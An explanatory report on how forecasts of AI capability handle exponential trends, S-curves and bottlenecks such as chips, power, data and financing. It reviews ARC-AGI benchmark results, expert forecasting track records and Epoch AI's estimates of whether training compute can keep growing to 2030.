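# How forecasts of AI capability treat trends and bottlenecks

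## What a trend forecast assumes and what a bottleneck changes

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future and how much computing power, money and electricity they will need. Much of it begins with trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast a quantity has grown and assuming that the rate will continue. But growth uses up inputs, and any of them can run short. A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits overall growth, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether to extend a trend or assume that a present limit will stop it.

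*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by the research institute Epoch AI, provides an example. Suppose two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years. A year later, the trend would give them 4,096 times the computing power they started with, but the whole world would have only 3,645 times that starting amount. From then on, their computing power could grow no faster than the world total, and by year ten a forecast that ignored this limit would be about three and a half times as high as one that included it.

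Demand from the two companies could also raise the limit in this example by increasing chip production. Epoch AI estimates that growth of 4× a year would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor per period. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time is log 2 / log g years, so a quantity that grows 5× a year doubles about every 5.2 months. Forecasters usually draw AI trends on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (as in 10, 100, 1,000). Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, and extending the trend means extending the line.

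No real quantity can follow that line forever. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at about $100 billion a year in August 2026. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that if it kept tripling, it would approach the size of the world economy in about six years. They conclude that either growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the economy, and they do not offer the extrapolation as a reasonable forecast. A forecaster can know that a ceiling exists without knowing when growth will begin to slow.

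The usual model of growth that slows is the S-curve, or sigmoid. It starts nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off. In its most common form, the logistic curve, the speed of growth at any moment is

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where y is the quantity, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is practically that of an exponential. At the inflection point, where y is half of L, the bracket has fallen to one half. Near the ceiling it is almost zero and growth stops.

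Take a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. Its later values depend on whether there is a ceiling, and where:

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 6,210 |

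After six years the two S-curves are less than 6% apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. With measurement errors of a few per cent, either could be mistaken for the exponential. The lower S-curve reaches its inflection point at year ten, and at year eight it is still only about four months behind the exponential.

According to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), early data on an S-curve contain much information about its growth rate and very little about its ceiling, and the reverse is true after the inflection point. Three perfect measurements would be enough to find the ceiling if the forecaster knew that the curve was logistic, but real data contain noise, and nobody knows in advance what form the slowdown will take. Some S-curves are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so no earlier data, however precise, could distinguish a low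 ceiling from a high one.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point moved along with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. In the best-known historical case, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production increased. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that an AI trend will soon bend, but it doesn't justify assuming the trend will continue in a straight line, since a ceiling could be near even if the data can't show where it is.

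A long exponential may also consist of several stacked S-curves. You and Bye consider this possibility for AI revenue. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, growth slowed to 3× in 2024, and coding agents set off a new surge around the end of 2025. Total revenue could keep climbing even as each product saturated, if new products arrived in time. A trend can also bend upward. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, which could happen if AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

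### The inputs to AI progress

Developers build a model using training compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones raise algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. All three require money, which in the long run has to come from customers.

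Forecasters combine compute and algorithms into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer uses ten times as much training compute as before, with methods that need a third of the compute for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, applies the same multiplication to the total stock of AI hardware. It assumes that each year chip performance per dollar grows by 1.5×, investment in chips by 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency by 3×. The product is 11.25×, which the report rounds down to 10× a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

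Because the factors multiply, if one stops growing, the total still grows, but more slowly. If investment stayed constant, better chips and algorithms would still multiply the total by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year. This calculation assumes the factors are independent, but they may not be, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives current growth rates for compute, chips and training costs. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* covers the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at 3× a year, but adds that existing studies cannot rule out anything from 2× to 6×.

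| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies, since GPT-4 | 1.7× | 16 months | Epoch AI |
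| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7.6 months | Bengio and colleagues |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | 4.7× | 5.4 months | You and Bye |

The table has no row for data because forecasters mostly treat it as a stock that models use up. Some of the other rates are consistent with each other. Multiplying spending growth of 1.7× by a 1.49× gain in performance per dollar gives about 2.5×, the measured growth in new chip capacity. But training compute grows twice as fast per year as new chip capacity, so either training runs must keep getting longer or the largest run must take a rising share of the world's chips.

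To turn a forecast of inputs into a forecast of capability, forecasters use scaling laws, measured relationships in which ten times more training compute improves performance by a predictable amount. These have held across a millionfold range of model sizes. Bengio and colleagues caution that these empirical patterns may fail beyond the observed range, and that they predict technical scores, not economic value. OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though it had improved in line with scaling laws. Other forecasters extrapolate a measure of capability directly. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability (usually 50%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

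### How a bottleneck stops mattering

AI chip production in 2025 is a simple example of a bottleneck. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging joins them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory limited production that year, and logic dies did not. Making more logic dies would therefore have added few finished chips.

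Such a limit can stop mattering in four ways: the supply of the input grows, another input replaces it, people use it more efficiently, or a new method removes the need for it.

The most obvious way to relieve a bottleneck is to add supply. Bengio and colleagues estimate that, at current growth rates, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. They judge that construction in the United States will probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so energy is unlikely to stop the growth of compute this decade, although the top of their range is well above 10. New supply also has a lead time, the time between the decision to build something and its first use. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a shortage that exists today can end within the period of a forecast.

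Money can become more plentiful in the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced a $50 billion construction programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Broadcom and Google, both suppliers to Anthropic, made much of this borrowing easier by promising to absorb part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion of the chip debt, which Broadcom backed, and asked 8.5% on a smaller portion that lacked Broadcom's backing and ranked lower for repayment. They were lending against expected growth, so credit could shrink again if revenue disappoints.

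Substitution replaces the scarce input with another. Developers who run short of text can train on images and video, which exist in far larger quantities. But a frame of video contains less meaning than a paragraph, and developers need new techniques for models to learn much from it.

Using computing power more efficiently gets more work out of the existing supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8× as much agent work as a year earlier.

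A new method may remove the need for the input. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose solutions, a program can check them, and the correct ones become training material, so no more human-written text is needed. Bengio and colleagues note that this works where a check is possible. Answers in creative writing or strategic planning are hard to verify, and errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

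A forecast that a bottleneck will hold therefore assumes that none of the four, alone or in combination, will provide enough relief in time. A forecast that it will ease must also account for other inputs, because relieving one can leave another as the limit. For example, more memory and packaging would allow more chips, but those chips would need power.

### Three approaches to forecasting

Some forecasters assume by default that the trend will continue. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended growth of 4–5× a year as the baseline for training compute, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Its current figure of 5× suggests that the baseline has held, but developers disclose little about recent models, and the largest training run Epoch AI lists is still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,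 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, the method's strengths are that it is grounded in observed data and lets forecasters compare several independent trends. Its weakness is that it assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Other forecasters model the inputs and their limits. They estimate how far chips, power, data and money can each grow and base the forecast on the tightest limit, or they calculate when compute will reach the amount they think some capability requires. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report took the second approach, using the human brain as its reference point, and gave a median date of around 2050 for human-level AI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than the report had assumed, and Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses with updated trends that give central estimates around 2030. The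 assumptions in such models are explicit, so critics can dispute them one by one. But the models still rely on extrapolated trends, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

A third group expects present limits to hold, whether the limit is an input that is running out or something that current systems do badly. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate, argues that large language models lack the world models and planning ability that human-level intelligence requires, and that a different design is necessary. Economic sceptics accept that capable systems may arrive soon but expect regulation, the limits of robotics and slow-moving organisations to delay their effects. Limits sometimes hold for decades. Passenger aircraft reached about 500 knots around 1960 and have stayed there. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares this to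 a scenario in which AI progress stalls by 2030. It considers a stall plausible, along with slower progress, continued rapid progress and acceleration.

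## Forecasts that AI's present weaknesses would last

A forecast that models will keep failing at what they fail at today also extends a trend, but a flat one. A test score near zero looks much the same whether the first real gains are six months or twenty years away. Some forecasters have nevertheless named specific tests or dates, and enough time has passed to check their predictions.

### ARC-AGI-2

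The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

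*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best scores on the first edition were still around 34%. In late 2024, OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The preview scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000.

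ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released a harder edition in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search had solved and added types that reasoning models got wrong. In one puzzle, each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the colour of the shapes' outlines determines the side of the grid where the solver stacks them. A third kind applies a rule repeatedly, and the solver must place each object before working out where the next one goes. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, and the median time for a correct solution was 2.2 minutes. The average participant solved about 60%.

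The designers of ARC-AGI-2 expected its puzzles to resist scaling because they required applying several rules at once, or rules whose use depended on context, and the models of the time tended to fix on surface patterns. ARC Prize's launch post (2025) said that the missing abilities do not emerge spontaneously from "scaling up". Its *ARC-AGI-2* page said: "Log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2." Log-linear scaling means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of points. ARC Prize thought success would require new methods of adapting to each puzzle during the test, or a new kind of system. It estimated that o3 might reach 15–20% with thousands of dollars of computing per puzzle, and set no date for anything higher.

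In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0% at its medium setting, and Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as probably noise. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 public competition reached 24% with a small model and synthetic training puzzles. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a score of 84.6% in February 2026, which ARC Prize had verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 85.0%, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* puts its cost at $1.87 per puzzle, compared with $13.62 for Deep Think. By September 2026 the score had reached 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra*.

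The expected barrier had also included cost. ARC Prize spent $17 per puzzle on its human testers and guessed that people could do the work for $2–5. GPT-5.5 cost less per puzzle than either amount.

The foundation may still have been right that progress needed new ideas. Nobody tried scaling alone, and ARC Prize (2025) credits much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly revises a solution in response to feedback. But knowing that progress needs new ideas isn't enough to predict how long they will take. In this case, scores rose from a level indistinguishable from noise to 84.6% in nine months.

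Some of the gain may also be narrower than it looks. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number-to-colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles. Models can generate such puzzles themselves because a program can check each answer, as in mathematics and programming. This training could make the private test puzzles much easier even if they remain secret.

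### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The third edition, from March 2026, is meant to close that shortcut. It has small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones. Players receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two people completed the first time they encountered them.

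The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an AI completes, it earns

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a good but typical human needed and a is the number the AI needed, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. Twice as many actions earn 25%, and five times as many earn 4%. Testers stop the run at about that point. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. A result near zero can therefore come from a system that has made some progress but plays wastefully.

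At release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

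ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Most of the model's shortfall from a perfect score therefore came from limits on how much of its earlier work it could carry forward.

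Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison, including in the outlet's own coverage, to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

ARC Prize also reported that one of its own forecasts was wrong. Before the launch, its staff expected AI to remain less action-efficient than humans, because they thought a model that eventually solved a game would still need far more exploration. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation does not call Astra human-level in general, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. The scores also do not rule out that OpenAI trained the model on similar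 games.

### Expert forecasts of test scores

The ARC puzzles could be an unusual case, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers several tests. It surveyed AI scientists, economists, other specialists, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) in November and December 2025. One question concerned the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* had reported earlier in 2025 that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools.

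The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set from the third quarter of 2025.

The organisers replace the problems regularly, so models could score lower on later sets, although the institute will count a score of at least 33% when it settles the question. A reader commented below the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had solved one each, and three different ones between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast amounted to about two problems. The forecast was too low by about three problems, a smaller error than "five years early" suggests.

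An older tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, shows the same pattern. It collected forecasts for three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that AI went on to achieve, and superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Any one of these misses could be bad luck, but the forecasts underestimated progress on all three tests.

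Forecasters do not always guess too low, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Test | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
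| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters looked only a year ahead and had a trend to extend. On four of the tests, models already scored well above the bottom of the scale, and on the fifth, FrontierMath, o3 raised the score from 2% to 24% at around the time of the survey. The experts forecasting progress on the hard programming problems, by contrast, had little more than scores near zero to work from.

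### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had made much the same distinction in March 2025 in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). He accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks that models already do to some minimal standard. For tasks they cannot do at all, he thinks forecasters should ask how hard the tasks are in themselves: how much data exists, how difficult it is to get a reward signal (a measure of whether an attempt succeeded), and how much computation the human brain needs for them.

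Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of the current kind. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Deep learning then produced systems whose inner workings nobody had specified. Economists next described AI as a "prediction machine", which suited the systems of the mid-2010s but not later models that wrote text and produced images. Erdil also reproduces Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which omits programming, mathematics, question answering and image generation.

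Erdil applies the same criticism to an economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of those would be profitable. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Cutting the cost of these tasks by about 15% raises productivity on them by 17.6%, which adds roughly 0.8% across all tasks. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable figure for somewhat better language models. But the calculation fixes the list of tasks in advance, and he expects most of the gains to come from tasks that are not yet on the list.

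His alternative is to treat the brain as proof that a task is possible. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so 10²⁴ operations should be enough for training. Developers passed that amount around 2023. For most tasks they also have as much data as a human sees in a lifetime, so the missing part is the learning algorithm. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that this took fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

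Erdil assumes that developers are equally likely to find an algorithm as good as the brain's at any order of magnitude of total computation between the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations they have already used and 10⁴⁵. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16–20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

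The number depends heavily on the range. An upper end of 10⁴⁰ would have given 30% before halving, and nothing in the argument shows that research progress is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. The approach works better for ranking tasks by how soon models will master them. Erdil's criteria suggested that models would master ARC-AGI-2 soon, because a program can easily generate puzzles and check answers, which made data and reward signals plentiful. Extending a line from the 3% score made the task look hard.

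### "Unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and named the weaknesses he expected to disappear. He divided progress into training compute, algorithmic efficiency and what he called "unhobbling", which means training or deploying a model differently so that it can use abilities it already has. A hobbled model is like a capable person who has to write an essay by putting down the first words that come to mind. He expected the result by 2027 to resemble a remote worker whom a company could hire.

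One limit on Aschenbrenner's list, that models mostly answered without thinking first, no longer holds. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, about three months after his essays appeared, and the leap on the original ARC puzzles followed before the end of the year. Aschenbrenner had recently worked at OpenAI and may have known that such a model was coming.

Another weakness was that models could not use a computer as an office worker does. They have since improved enough to be useful, but they still fail often. The best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. On the offline part of a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, Astra earns 72.6% with partial credit and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. But it completes only 41.4% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

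He also expected models to move from short exchanges to projects lasting days or weeks. They have moved part of the way, as METR's time horizons indicate, and coding agents now work through long sequences of steps without a person directing each one.

The item he called onboarding has changed least. A new employee spends the first weeks learning how a company works, whereas a model starts each job with whatever its instructions contain. Developers have partly worked around this. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up during a long session and can search earlier parts of that session, though OpenAI still describes the feature as experimental. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses indicates how much such methods can achieve within one task. These methods don't change the model itself, so it keeps a skill learned on a job only as long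 as someone supplies the notes.

### Weaknesses that remain

Critics of language models have often said that some particular ability is beyond them. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, suggests that such critics state the limit now and agree to change their minds if a model passes it. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, himself dismissed language models as toys until about 2021. He lists four proposed limits and judges three of them already partly wrong by March 2025, because models could learn from a handful of examples, play chess at a higher level than the games they had trained on, and reason through more steps by writing them out.

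The fourth was that models cannot produce new knowledge. Carlini thought this might hold, but he found it difficult to state exactly, since most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. OpenAI has since reported that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Whether this result counts as new knowledge depends on how the term is defined.

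Yann LeCun's argument against language models does state a mechanism. A model of this kind produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In lectures in 2023, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. He concluded that longer answers were bound to fail and that only a major redesign could help.

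The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model cannot notice and repair its mistakes, which reasoning models often do. When ARC Prize let Astra write its own software for one of the games, the model built a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. Even without repair, cutting the error rate tenfold would raise the formula's limit on length, allowing answers ten times as long at the same reliability.

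LeCun's other objection, that language models lack a world model, is harder to answer. He means an internal picture of how things behave that lets an agent plan, and he thinks text is too poor a source for one. He points out that by age four, a child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. ARC Prize observed Astra build compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games and plan with them, which counts against any claim that language models cannot form such a picture. But games on small grids with fixed rules are very different from the physical world, which is the main subject of LeCun's argument.

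The ARC Prize Foundation raised a related doubt in April 2026. It argued that reasoning models work where they already have enough knowledge of the field and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right, whereas people can reason in areas they know little about. Collecting that knowledge and building ways to check answers is expensive, so on this view automation spreads one field at a time, as companies find it worth paying for. Astra's success in games it had not seen is evidence against the first condition. The second still looks sound, because each of those games has a definite winning state.

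Reliability has improved but is still a problem. In OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations, Astra's rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An error rate of 4% matters little in a draft that someone will read but a great deal in a process that runs unattended. Gary Marcus has criticized METR's time horizons on similar grounds, because a model can reach a given horizon while failing half the tasks of that length.

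Test scores may also rise without much change in useful work. In OpenAI's own table, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, while the score on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, went from 59.9% to 60.3% and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, went from 60.9 to 61.2. Other practical tests improved considerably, such as OpenAI's internal database migrations, where the success rate rose from 42.7% to 63.9%. The technology writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

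AI companies' revenue is evidence against the common complaint that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is, because customers pay for work they find useful. In December 2024, the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025, which turned out to be somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. The complaint would have led one to expect predictions that were too low for scores and too high for revenue.

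Naam's flat line on research tasks deserves some weight, since those tasks are closer than puzzles to the work that matters. ARC-AGI-2 offered the same kind of evidence in May 2025. Unlike a puzzle solution, a good research result can take months to recognise, which makes the reward signal slow and expensive to obtain. On Erdil's criteria, that is a reason to expect slower progress on research than on puzzles.

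## Whether computing power for training can keep growing to 2030

Much of the progress described so far came with larger training runs, which need more chips and electricity. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined how far these supplies could grow in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* Training compute was then growing about 4× a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak (2×) or genome sequencing (3.3×). Epoch AI concluded that this growth could probably continue until 2030, when the largest training run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is 10,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

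### Method

Epoch AI considered four limits: power, chip manufacture, data and latency (the delays that remain however many chips a developer uses). It used factory plans, utilities' forecasts and other industry projections to estimate how far suppliers or engineers could raise each limit by 2030. It then calculated the largest training run each limit would allow, assuming that a run could last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain roughly 10–40% of the available chips or power. The tightest limit determines the overall estimate.

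Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gave each a low, middle and high value and drew random combinations from those ranges. It linked some of the draws. For example, power supply tends to grow quickly in the simulations where chip production does, since the same investment boom would drive both.

The table shows the resulting ranges. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time.

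| Limit | Conditions in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacture | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

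At the low end of the estimated range for training across several sites, the available power would support a run only a tenth as large as the trend requires. With growth of 4× a year, training runs would reach that limit only about 20 months before they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A large error in the estimated power supply therefore makes a fairly small difference to when the trend stops.

Epoch AI also did not count synthetic data, which models generate, or any expansion of the power supply beyond what utilities and analysts already forecast. Either could ease the constraints on training.

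### The power calculation

The starting point is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of servers, networking and cooling brings the total to 1,700 watts per chip. The training run therefore needed 27 megawatts (MW) of power capacity.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs:

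- Chips perform about 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year, which makes them roughly 4 times as efficient by 2030.
- Developers were starting to train with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which doubles the operations per watt.
- Training runs were getting about 20% longer each year, or 3 times as long by 2030. A run that takes three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment.

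The power required is then

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts (GW)

This is about 200 times the power used to train Llama, and Epoch AI rounds it to 6 GW. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 GW |
| Developers stay with 16-bit numbers | 11 GW |
| Runs get no longer | 17 GW |
| Training compute grows 5× a year for six years | 18 GW |
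| Chips get no more efficient | 23 GW |

The forecast of power demand would change most if chips stopped becoming more efficient, but that is unlikely, since their efficiency has improved steadily for more than a decade. The assumed growth rate of training compute is more likely to be wrong. Raising it from 4× to Epoch AI's current estimate of 5× a year adds about as much to the forecast as assuming that training runs don't get longer.

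The longer runs are also doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that training times had grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Llama's run took 72 days, so a threefold increase still fits within nine months, but developers can make that increase only once. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers use more chips and power to make up the difference.

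Epoch AI estimated that US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024 and would reach 90 GW in 2030 if capacity grew by 15% a year. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

This is only slightly more than the 6 GW it would need. AI gets whatever power other uses leave over, so the estimate is sensitive to their growth. It assumes that ordinary computing grows 8% a year. If that growth were 11%, the highest rate in the forecasts Epoch AI consulted, the same company would have about 5.5 GW.

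A single site was unlikely to supply 8 GW, so developers would have to spread the run across several. Each site would process part of the data, and the sites would exchange their updates to the model after every batch. Around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would still have time for 240 million exchanges, enough for a run far above the trend. The amount of data per exchange is a tighter limit. With one 2024 network switch, a model with 16 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would need about five seconds per exchange. But developers can add switches and fibres, which cost little compared with the chips.

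The cost of power stations was not the main obstacle either. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants for a cluster would add about 20% to the cost of its chips in 2024 and 40% by 2030. But new transmission lines and grid connections could take many years.

### Chip manufacture

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and no developer could buy all of them.

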